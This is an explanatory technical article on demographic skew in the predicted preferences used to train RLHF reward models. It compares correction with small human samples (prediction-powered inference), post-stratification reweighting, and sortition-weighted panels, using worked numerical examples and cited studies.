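# Whether demographic skew in predicted preferences should be corrected, reweighted or left explicit

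## What predicted preferences are and how they come to be skewed

A predicted preference is a model's estimate of which of two responses a person or group would choose, used in place of asking them. AI companies use these estimates late in training, when they adjust a language model to give answers people like better. The model writes too many answers during this stage for people to judge them all, so a second model, called the reward model, scores each answer by how strongly people would probably prefer it. Training then makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

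The estimates match the preferences of some demographic groups more closely than those of others, and this systematic difference is called demographic skew. A system trained on skewed predictions drifts toward the tastes of the groups they fit best, and the developer may not notice because the average reward still rises. What to do about the skew depends on its source and on the reference population, meaning the people whose preferences the designer wants the reward to represent.

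### From pairwise choices to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then ask human raters to choose between pairs of responses to the same prompt, and fit a reward model to those choices. Finally, the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Raters compare responses because people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one, as a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes.

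A choice carries no number, so the reward model needs a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a rater picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the two scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split. If they differ by 1, it predicts that about 73% of choices go to the higher-scored response, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}))$ over all the pairs. Because the predictions depend only on differences between scores, adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt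 does not change them.

The formula has no term for the rater. If 58 of 100 raters pick reply X and 42 pick reply Y, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(0.58/0.42) \approx 0.32$, whether all 100 lean slightly toward X or they form two camps with firm, opposite preferences.

The last step of RLHF can then magnify the lean. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for straying from the original model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, write the ideal end point as

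$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta\, r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probabilities, $Z_x$ makes the new ones sum to one, and $\beta$ sets how hard the reward pulls. The odds of X against Y grow by a factor of $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. With $\beta = 10$ (a value chosen only for illustration) and a gap of 0.32, that factor is about 25, so a model that used to write X and Y equally often would write X about 96% of the time. A modest majority among the raters has become near-unanimity in the output. This is why a few percentage points of skew can matter a good deal when opinion is close to even.

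### Where predictions replace human raters

Every reward model uses a limited set of human choices to predict preferences between responses that no human has compared. Language models now also supply choices in place of human raters, most often by acting as judges. A developer gives a strong model the prompt, both responses and some instructions, and records its choice as if a human rater had made it. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works this way, with a written principle in the instructions to guide the choice. Lambert calls it the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RLHF.

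The main attraction of AI labels is their price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human preference label costs $1 or more and an AI label less than one cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes et al., 2026) compared the two at equal budgets, using estimates of $1.30 per human example and about one cent per synthetic example on helpfulness tasks. Synthetic data delivered most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three base models. It never did so on summarisation.

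These results explain why developers use model labels, but they don't show whose preferences the labels match. Banerjee and colleagues measured success by how often another language model picked the trained model's answers, so the evaluation also relied on a model's predictions. They compared this second model's picks with those of two of the paper's authors on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, the model agreed with them 72% and 76% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 80% of the time. That is reasonable agreement, but a check against two people can't reveal differences between groups.

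Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data the reverse. For demographic skew the bias is the trouble, since buying more labels averages out noise and leaves bias where it was. (Human data is low-bias only with respect to the people who supplied it, of course.)

A model can also simulate a survey respondent by answering as a member of a named group. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) tested three ways of giving the model its group: as the answer to an earlier survey question, in a short self-description, or in an instruction to pretend to be a member. The technique has a mixed record for accuracy, but researchers still use it. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, includes simulated users alongside human ones in experiments on personalised training.

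A language model's leanings can substitute for people's preferences even when humans supply all the labels, and this is the least visible form of substitution. Developers normally build a reward model from a pretrained language model. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small one that outputs a single score, then train the result. The reward model therefore starts training with any leanings the language model had.

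### Sampling skew, prediction error and real disagreement

In the earlier example of replies X and Y, suppose the reference population consists of two groups, A and B. Group A makes up 55% of the population but 80% of the raters. In group A, 65% of people prefer X, compared with 30% in group B. Suppose also that a language model overstates this difference when it predicts each group's choices.

| | Share of population | Share of raters | Prefer X | Model's prediction for X |
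|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55% | 80% | 65% | 90% |
| Group B | 45% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Total, weighted by raters | | | 58% | 74% |
| Total, weighted by population | | | 49.25% | 54% |

Among the raters, 58% favour X, but 50.75% of the population favours Y. The predictions are not mistaken, and every rater may have answered carefully. X wins because group A has too much weight among the raters. This part of demographic skew is sampling skew.

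*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect with real people. It records 8,011 conversations between 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, and 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, often about values or controversies, and rated up to four answers on a slider. A survey links each rating to the person's background. The participants include samples of 300 people each from the UK and the US, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues drew panels of 100 from the US sample, let each panel choose the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. All-male panels chose models that served the population worse than those chosen by mixed panels. All-white panels apparently chose models that served the population as a whole better than those chosen by representative panels,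 but served non-white people worse.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) notes that public preference datasets seldom include demographic data this detailed, so a developer who downloads one usually can't tell how far its raters differ from the population. PRISM is an exception, but its raters skew White, Western and educated, and all of them speak English.

Prediction error is a separate fault. The model in the example puts X at 90% in group A and 10% in group B. Weighting those figures by the true population shares gives X 54%, so the wrong reply still wins. The model exaggerates by treating group membership as more decisive than it is. The opposite error, flattening, erases real differences between or within groups. A model that put X at 49.25% in both groups would get the total exactly right but both groups wrong. Santurkar and colleagues found a stark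 case of flattening in OpenAI's text-davinci-003, whose answers to a survey question gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%.

Even with the right weights and perfect predictions, 65% of group A would still want X and 70% of group B would still want Y, so about half the population would prefer the other reply whichever one the reward favours. A contested preference is a choice like this one, which divides the reference population for reasons other than noise or carelessness.

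That last condition is hard to verify. Kirk and colleagues found that even the best single language model for the US sample would be a participant's first choice among four only 45% of the time, and that people who had asked practically the same question still gave different ratings. Both findings are consistent with real disagreement, but raters who answer haphazardly would produce similar results. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded answers are not preferences, because people respond without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. So some apparent disagreement is noise, and a designer has to establish how much before treating the rest as contested.

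### Evidence that reward models are skewed

The most direct test comes from Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, who examined seven open reward models on PRISM and on OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues had built OpinionQA from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in surveys by the Pew Research Center, with answers broken down by 60 US demographic groups. They also supplied the measure. For each question it takes the distance between two distributions of answers, counting a near miss on an ordered scale as less serious than a far one, and rescales the result so that 1 is a perfect match and 0 the worst possible. Elle attached each answer option to its question, had the reward model score every option, turned the scores into percentages, and compared these with what each group had answered. (PRISM's answers have no natural order, so Elle used a different distance there.)

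How well a reward model fitted people's preferences depended more on the model than on the demographic group. Against all PRISM respondents together, the best of the seven models scored 0.930 and the worst 0.732. The ranking of groups by fit was much more stable across models. On OpinionQA, the rankings from pairs of models correlated at 0.67 on average, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was very high for income brackets (0.91) and political parties (0.83), but weak for ethnic groups (0.3). A developer who swaps one reward model for another may therefore get a much better fit overall, but still fit the same income brackets worst.

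Elle ran the models between March and November 2024, so none is current. The measure also favors spread-out predictions. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, warn that such predictions tend to match a spread-out group better even when they capture the group's views no better. For that reason, a reward model with flat scores could look well aligned, and a group whose members disagree could look well served by all seven models.

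Occhipinti and colleagues checked their own results against this effect. They compared 23 open-weight language models with 971 human annotators in judging how polite, intimate or offensive a text is. With no demographic information in the prompt, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators, and about equally close to those of men and women. Among models without instruction training, the gap between White and Black annotators averaged 0.089 on the same 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to shifting more than a third of the predicted answers one step along a five-point scale. The gap was about half as large among instruction-trained models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) reports that judgments of what is legally reasonable similarly lean toward those of older, White, male and more educated respondents.

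Elle's reward models skewed differently, fitting people from the American South with less formal education best. The tests used different models and questions and were run at different times, so they don't establish whether reward models in general skew differently from judges. A designer therefore has to measure the direction of the skew on the reward model in use.

More recent reward models also have this problem. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test of a Skywork reward model in which only the demographic attribute in the prompt changed and the response stayed identical. Scores were systematically higher when the prompt mentioned a white or male person. A constant bonus for one prompt cancels out when training compares responses to that same prompt, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies. However, the reward model also scored responses higher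 when their content was tailored to the demographic version of the prompt, and this effect does not cancel out. Training on these scores would therefore teach a language model to answer the two versions differently.

Pretraining explains part of the skew. Christian and colleagues studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, by scoring every item in a model's vocabulary as a one-word answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models ranked words of agency, like "freedom" and "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and words of communion, like "love" and "friends", lower. The underlying language models' word probabilities showed the same split before any reward training.

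To test whether training on human choices removes the difference, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on both base models with identical data and settings. In a run on about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early but stopped about a third of the way through. The two base models came close together only after roughly 100,000 pairs, and a third, Qwen, still differed from both. The experiment used one-word answers, which differ greatly from ordinary conversation, and it measured values rather than fit to demographic groups. But it shows that two developers with the same raters and the same answers can end up with different rewards, and better recruitment of raters can't remove that part of the error.

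### Five responses

A reward designer who finds demographic skew can respond in five ways.

- Correction uses a sample of human answers to estimate the prediction error and remove it, which in the example would pull the model's 90% and 10% back toward 65% and 30%.
- Reweighting changes how much each rater or group counts, so that group A's answers weigh 55% and group B's 45%.
- A group-conditioned reward scores the same reply differently depending on the user's group, favouring X for members of A and Y for members of B.
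- A distributional reward model outputs a spread of scores, or several reward functions with weights, and so keeps the division over X and Y visible where a single number would hide it.
- Declining to predict means that the designer does not let a model guess the answer to a contested preference at all.

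## Correcting predictions with a small sample of human answers

Supporters of correction treat a predicted preference as an easily obtained measurement with an unknown bias. To estimate that bias, they propose that the designer ask a modest number of people for their preferences and compare the answers with the model's predictions for the same people. The designer then subtracts the average error from the predictions for everyone else.

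*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave this method its current name and general form. The paper contrasts it with two simpler options. Treating predictions as real answers is easy but carries any bias into the conclusion, while using only a small set of real answers is valid but imprecise. The method aims to keep the validity of the real answers and gain some of the precision that a large number of predictions can add. Survey statisticians had long used the same formula for averages, under the name "difference estimator". Prediction-powered inference extends it to other quantities and needs no assumptions about the model that supplies the predictions.

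### The estimator, step by step

In the running example, 65% of group A and 30% of group B prefer reply X. For each person $i$, $h_i$ is 1 if they prefer X and 0 if they prefer Y. The model's prediction $f_i$ is 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B.

The designer first averages the predictions over a very large number $N$ of people in the reference population, which gives 54%. Next, the designer draws $n$ people at random, asks them, and works out the residual $h_i - f_i$ for each. Residuals average −25 points in group A and +20 points in group B, so across the population they average $0.55 \times (-25) + 0.45 \times 20 = -4.75$ points. The prediction-powered estimate is the sum of the two averages:

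$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i).$$

On average this comes to 54 − 4.75 = 49.25%, the true figure. This works however bad the model is, because the predictions cancel in the expected value: $E[f] + E[h] - E[f] = E[h]$. The only requirement is that the people asked are a random sample of the population that the predictions cover.

An unbiased estimate can still be noisy. When $N$ is very large, the variance of the corrected estimate is about $\mathrm{Var}(h - f)/n$, while the variance of the human answers alone is $\mathrm{Var}(h)/n$. So the predictions help only if the residuals vary less than the answers do. In the example, the residuals have a variance of 0.270, against 0.250 for the answers, because the 35% of group A who prefer Y each produce a residual of −0.9 and the 30% of group B who prefer X each produce one of +0.9. With 400 human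 answers, the standard error is 2.60 points for the corrected estimate and 2.50 for the human answers alone, so the designer would have done slightly better without the model.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by multiplying the predictions by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\right), \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(h, f)}{(1 + n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

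With $\lambda = 0$ the estimate doesn't use the model, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the plain correction. The bracket is zero on average, so any fixed $\lambda$ leaves the estimate unbiased, and $\lambda^*$ minimises its variance. In the example, the covariance is 0.0693 and the variance of the predictions is 0.1584, so $\lambda^*$ is about 0.44. This equals the true gap between the groups divided by the predicted gap, 35/80, so the tuning shrinks the model's exaggerated gap to its real size.

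| Estimate of support for X | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Equivalent number of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions alone | +4.75 | close to 0 | |
| 400 human answers alone | 0 | 2.50 | 400 |
| Plain correction | 0 | 2.60 | 371 |
| Tuned correction, λ = 0.44 | 0 | 2.34 | 455 |

Predictions that exaggerate the difference between two groups can therefore add noise even after the correction has removed their bias. These predictions are still useful because they get the direction of the difference right, and scaling them down makes them worth about 55 extra human answers.

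A designer could get the same standard error of 2.34 points without the predictions, by averaging the human answers within each group and combining the two averages by population share. The predictions here depend only on group membership, so they can't add more than the known group sizes do. To do better, a model would have to predict differences among people in the same group.

Close calls also require many human answers. The true figure is only 0.75 points below an even split, so the tuned estimate would still put X ahead about 37% of the time. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.75 points would take roughly 15,000 human answers with the model's predictions and 17,000 without them.

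The table also assumes that the designer knows the best $\lambda$, but in practice the designer has to estimate it from the same small sample. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic proved that tuning $\lambda$ never does worse than using human answers alone as the sample grows large. Mani, Xu and colleagues showed in *No Free Lunch* (2025) that this guarantee fails in small samples. For normally distributed data, tuning helps only if the correlation between predictions and answers exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human answers. The example's correlation of 0.35 requires at least 11 answers, while a correlation of 0.1 would require at least 103.

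Using the same answers to choose $\lambda$ and to estimate the average also makes the result look more certain than it is. In a test on protein data with 20 real measurements, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true value 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the measurements alone. Choosing $\lambda$ on one half of the sample, applying it to the other half and then swapping avoids the problem, but tuning then needs about twice as many answers before it helps.

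### What happens on real surveys

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on three questions from US surveys. One asked what people had eaten in the past day, which the researchers converted to calories. The others asked whether people live better than their parents did at the same age, and how well Supreme Court justices keep politics out of their decisions. Four language models (GPT-4o mini and three open models with about 8 billion parameters) predicted each person's answer. Some predictions came from prompts that gave the person's demographics, with or without a character sketch drawn from past answers. Others came from models further trained on survey responses. The researchers then corrected each set of predictions with 100 human answers.

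Without correction, the estimated averages were off by 35% to 86%, depending on the method. The plain correction cut the average error to between 7% and 19%, but it was less precise than the 100 human answers alone, as in the example. The tuned correction reduced the error to about 3% to 5% and was as precise as roughly 101 to 107 human answers. The best single result, for calories, was equivalent to 114 answers.

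The fall in error came mostly from asking 100 people, which removed the bias. The language models' predictions contributed the equivalent of a few more respondents. The average value of $\lambda$ was 0.3 for living standards, 0.15 for calories and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the tuned estimates consisted mostly of the human answers.

Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, found gains of a similar size over a much wider range of questions. They took 37 opinion questions and 46 health questions from two large US surveys and predicted the answers from demographic details that also appear in census data on more than three million people. If the predictions capture a share $R^2$ of the variation in answers, $n$ human answers become worth about $n/(1 - R^2)$, so an $R^2$ of 0.10 adds the equivalent of 11% more answers. Conventional statistical models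 trained on earlier waves of the same surveys added an average of 12% for health and 7.5% for opinions. The best language models added less than 3% for both.

Wei and Zhu used GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, and stronger models now exist. But the health model was trained on more than six million past responses and still gained only 12%, which suggests that the main limit is how little a demographic profile reveals about a person's answers. Language models were most clearly useful for new questions. Without any answers to the self-rated health question, GPT-5-mini predicted them about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 people's answers to it.

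Correcting an accurate predictor with a small sample can make its predictions worse. In *Beyond the Mean*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) used 74 respondents to correct predictions of how accurate 1,392 other South Koreans would rate claims about COVID-19, on a scale from 1 to 4. The true average for false claims was 2.04. Correction improved the worst simulator's estimate from 1.77 to 2.12, but it moved another's from 2.02 to 2.11, further from the true average. All four prompted simulators ended up at 2.11 or 2.12 whatever their original estimates, most likely because the corrected figures mostly reproduced the views of the 74 respondents, who happened to be slightly more credulous than average.

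A designer could also use human answers to train a better predictor. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers on the calorie question between training and correction, and the error was lowest with 200 for training and 800 for correction. The same answers can't be used for both, as Choi and colleagues show. A model that has memorised its training answers has residuals of zero on them, so correcting with those answers removes no error, no matter how wrong the model is about everyone else.

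### From a corrected average to a corrected reward

A reward model has to score every reply, so a designer needs more than a corrected average. The same idea applies to the training objective. Let $\Delta_i$ be the gap between the scores of two replies, and let $h_i$ now record whether a person chose the first of them. The Bradley-Terry loss for that choice is $\log(1 + e^{\Delta_i}) - h_i\Delta_i$. Training on model labels $f_j$ and then adding the average difference between human and model losses gives

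$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log(1 + e^{\Delta_j}) - f_j\Delta_j\right] - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i - f_i)\Delta_i.$$

The left-hand sum is the ordinary training loss on predicted preferences. The right-hand sum raises the score of a reply where people chose it more often than the model predicted, and lowers it where they chose it less often. On average, the total equals the loss that human labels on every pair would have given. But a neural network flexible enough to memorise the $n$ human-labelled pairs can push the right-hand sum down without limit, so the proofs for simple statistical models don't automatically apply.

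*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) develops versions of this correction for language models that learn directly from preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models* (2026) does the same for image generators. Its corrected training beat plain training on synthetic labels, most clearly when those labels disagreed most with people. It was also competitive with training on human labels alone, while using far fewer human labels. This result is the best evidence here that correction can improve trained models as well as estimates. But it concerns the overall gap between synthetic and human labels, and closing that gap does not necessarily make the predictions equally good for every group.

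Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, targeted the differences between groups directly, without using new human answers. They had GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group, and selected pairs of answers that a reward model scored very differently. They then trained the reward model to give both answers in a pair the same score, with a penalty for moving its parameters far from their starting values.

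To measure the effect, Li and colleagues counted how often a reward model and the members of a group preferred the same reply, and took the largest difference between any two groups. Averaged over nine attributes such as age, religion and ethnicity, this difference fell from 5.9 to 3.4 percentage points for a Gemma reward model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for a Llama one. Part of the narrowing came from slightly lower agreement with some groups that the models had fitted well. The repair also lowered scores on tests of chat, safety and reasoning, by 3 to 6 points for Gemma and 5 to 11 for Llama. Li and colleagues tried several strengths of repair and reported the one that did best on the test data, so the results probably look better than they should.

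This method equalises scores, and equal scores are accurate only where people are evenly divided. Suppose that X and Y in the running example were the answers GPT-4o gave in the roles of groups A and B. The repaired reward model would predict a 50% split in both groups, 15 points too low for group A and 20 points too high for group B. The repair would remove the exaggeration, but also the real difference between the groups. The method also depends on GPT-4o portraying each group fairly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic pairs may not reflect real users or real conflicts of values.

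### Small groups, new questions and skewed samples

A correction that fixes the average can make a group's estimate worse. If the designer applies the overall adjustment of −4.75 points to each group in the example, group A's estimate improves from 90% to 85.25%, but group B's falls from 10% to 5.25%, further from the true 30%. Krsteski and colleagues found that applying the same correction to everyone's predicted answer to the calorie question reduced the error for six of the seven groups they report, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but raised it for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%).

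Good overall fit can hide similar problems before any correction. Choi and colleagues checked how well their best simulator reproduced the links between people's characteristics and their ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.85 overall but 0.40 among conservatives. (There were only 215 of them, and the uncertainty runs from 0 to 0.65.)

Estimating a separate correction for each group works, but each group then needs its own sample. Of 400 random answers, about 220 would come from group A and 180 from group B, giving standard errors of 3.2 and 3.4 points. A group that makes up 5% of the population would supply about 20 answers and have a standard error of around 11 points. A model that predicts the same thing for everyone in a group does not improve that group's estimate, because its predictions cancel out.

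A designer can recruit more people from small groups, which costs money but raises no statistical difficulty. Sharing information between groups is cheaper. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) presents a method that corrects many estimates at once and uses shrinkage to pull noisy estimates toward steadier values. This usually lowers the total error, but the estimate for a small group with unusual preferences is the most likely to become less accurate.

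Covering new questions is also expensive. The error on one question is a poor guide to the error on another, as the spread of $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.3 across Krsteski and colleagues' three questions suggests. At Lambert's estimate of a dollar or more per human label, 400 answers on each of 10,000 prompts would cost at least $4 million. A reward designer may not need a precise figure for every prompt, because the corrected training objective pools human answers across prompts. A few thousand answers can be enough to show that a model overstates, say, older people's liking for formal replies. But pooling removes only errors that follow a pattern the reward model can learn. If the model is too favourable to a group's view on immigration and too unfavourable to its view on religion, a single correction for that group will average the two errors and fix neither.

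Survey items also have fixed options, whereas a chatbot can write anything. This difference matters less in reward training, where people choose between two replies and so give a yes-or-no answer like the one in the example. The harder problem is that human answers measure the model's error on the replies people compared, and training then pushes the language model toward different kinds of replies, on which the error may differ. A designer would have to collect new human answers as training goes on.

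These corrections assume a random sample, and the people who label preference data are seldom one. Wei and Zhu warn that the method does not repair a survey that some kinds of people didn't answer. In the example, suppose the designer takes the human answers from the existing raters, 80% of whom belong to group A. Their residuals average −16 points, so the plain correction turns 54% into 38%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected prediction. The tuned correction with λ = 0.44 does land on 49.25%, but only because these predictions depend solely on group membership, so scaling them to the true gap has the same effect as restoring each group's population share. It would not help if the raters also differed from other members of their own group. The designer has to deal with the sampling skew before such a sample can reliably measure the prediction error.

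## Reweighting toward population shares

Reweighting deals with the sampling skew. It leaves every rater's answer as given and changes only how much the answer counts.

One argument for reweighting is that nobody chose the existing weights. Developers mostly rely on convenience samples, meaning whoever is available. In the running example, group A has 80% of the say over replies X and Y because more of its members signed up. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting one reward to conflicting answers already combines them into a collective choice. An unweighted reward model is therefore not neutral, since it uses the weights that recruitment happened to produce. Replacing those weights requires no new answers, only a record of each rater's group and some census figures.

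### From shares to weights

Survey researchers call the basic method post-stratification. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply it to training data. Each rater in group $g$ gets the weight

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g},$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the reference population and $S_g$ its share of the raters. The reward model then minimises a weighted version of the usual loss:

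$$L(r) = -\frac{\sum_i w_{g(i)} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x_i, y_{\text{rejected}})\big)}{\sum_i w_{g(i)}}.$$

In the example, a rater from group A gets a weight of 0.55/0.80 = 0.69 and a rater from group B gets 0.45/0.20 = 2.25. Support for X falls from 58% to 49.25%, the true figure, and Y wins. The reward model now scores X 0.03 below Y instead of 0.32 above it. With the earlier illustrative setting of $\beta = 10$, the trained language model would write X about 43% of the time instead of 96%. (Harder optimisation could still give the new majority nearly all the output, a separate problem that *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) tackles by aiming for output in proportion to population shares.)

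Weights reduce precision, because the total now leans heavily on a few people. The usual summary is Kish's effective sample size, which *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) defines as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

For the 1,000 raters in the example, the formula gives 719. It is an approximation that ignores how the answers vary. Calculating directly from the two groups gives a standard error of about 1.7 points, more than the 0.75 points that separate X from an even split. A new sample of 1,000 raters, recruited and weighted the same way, would therefore still put X ahead about a third of the time. Without weights, it would put X ahead practically every time. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.75 points would take about 20,000 raters in the same 80–20 mix.

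Developers have to apply the weights before they summarise the answers. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent developers reduce the answers on each pair of responses to a single majority label before training. If a developer did this to the 58–42 split over X and Y, the label would be X, and no later weighting could recover group B's objections.

Eckman and colleagues tested post-stratification in a simulation. They started with 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled, and simulated two equally common types of annotator, one more likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other less likely. They then deleted half the labels from the more sensitive type, and corrected for this by counting that type's remaining labels twice. Classifiers trained on the unbalanced labels gave worse estimates of the share of people who would find a tweet offensive, and the errors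 grew with the difference between the two types. Double counting made the estimates about as good as those from balanced labels. For hate speech, which was much rarer, it made no clear difference across all tweets, though it seemed to help on tweets that annotators disagreed about.

Accuracy at classifying tweets as offensive or not hardly changed in any of these comparisons. A developer who checks only how often a reward model picks the majority's choice could likewise miss a sampling skew that distorts the score gaps. But the simulation was favourable to weighting because the remaining annotators of the sensitive type were typical of that type, while real raters may be unusual members of their groups.

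Post-stratification also needs accurate population figures and enough raters in each group, as *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) notes. That study weighted its respondents to match AI users, who are younger and more educated than adults overall. So the weights depend on a decision about whom the reward should represent.

### Correct weights on wrong predictions

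A designer can reweight both human and predicted preferences. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) proposed reweighting the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-3 under the name "silicon sampling". GPT-3 learned from internet text, whose writers are not representative of voters. The researchers therefore took personal profiles from a nationally representative US survey and had the model answer as each person in turn, so that each group counted in proportion to its share of the population. The total is correct only if the model also predicts each group's answers well, a condition that Argyle and colleagues state.

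The model in the running example doesn't meet this condition. Correct population weights lower its overall prediction for X from 74% to 54%, but the remaining 4.75 points of error come from the predictions themselves, so the wrong reply still gets the higher prediction.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) shows that language models exaggerated how much a person's profile determines their answers, and that weighting did little to correct this. The researchers gave models the profiles of people who had answered a survey in several European countries, then measured how much of the variation in answers the profiles could explain. The profiles explained 19% of the variation in the human answers, but 70% in a Gemini model's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. After the researchers applied the survey's own post-stratification weights, the figures were 18%, 69% and 73%.

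Reweighting can also be combined with correction, however. The plain correction in the example went wrong because the residuals for raters from the skewed pool averaged −16 points. Weighting those residuals by 0.69 and 2.25 changes their average to −4.75 points, which gives a corrected prediction of 49.25%.

### A panel chosen by lottery

The most developed test of reweighting on language models is Democratic Preference Optimization, which Sana, Wu and Wells introduced in February 2026 in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. Sortition means choosing people by lot, as citizens' assemblies do. Sana, Wu and Wells aimed to make PRISM's raters resemble US adults in ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age.

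The method first set a quota for each category of each attribute. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its share of the population, so a category with 20% of the population could fill between 18% and 22% of the seats. The largest panel that could be drawn from PRISM's raters under these rules had 145 members. Many panels met the quotas, and an algorithm called LEXIMIN gave each a probability of being drawn. LEXIMIN makes the least likely rater's chance of selection as high as possible, then the second least likely rater's, and so on. This prevents the lottery from excluding people whose combination of attributes makes them hard to fit into a panel.

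The lottery gives each rater $i$ a selection probability $\pi_i$, and Sana and colleagues used it in two ways. One version draws a single panel and trains only on its 145 members' answers. The other keeps all 1,394 raters and weights each by $\pi_i$. Every panel in the lottery meets the quotas, so the weighted total meets them too. Because no probability can exceed 1, no rater supplies more than 1/145 of the total weight. Both versions also average each rater's comparisons before combining raters, so people who rated more responses don't count for more.

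Sana and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. For comparison, they trained the same models on all the raters' preferences without weights, and on the preferences of 230 raters from PRISM's census-matched US sample. They tested the models against 75 principles that about 1,000 US adults had helped write and vote on in an earlier project. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers to every question five times.

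The table below shows the results for the largest model. The last column gives the average number of rival models, out of four, that ranked lower.

| Training data | Raters | Preference pairs | Approximate passes over the data | Rivals beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| All raters, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
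| All raters, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | | | | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons with unweighted training, the panel version won 61.8% of the time and the weighted version 52.0%. The order was the same for the smaller models.

The large gap between the panel and the weights needs explaining, because the two versions have the same objective on average. Write $L_i$ for rater $i$'s average loss and $k$ for the panel size. A panel's loss is the mean of $L_i$ over its members, and each rater is a member with probability $\pi_i$, so

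$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{panel}}] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = L_{\text{weighted}}.$$

Better representation of the population therefore can't explain why a panel would generally do better than the weights. This panel may have been a lucky draw. The reported confidence interval for its win rate, 60.2% to 63.4%, doesn't account for that possibility, because it reflects variation between rankings and not between panels or training runs.

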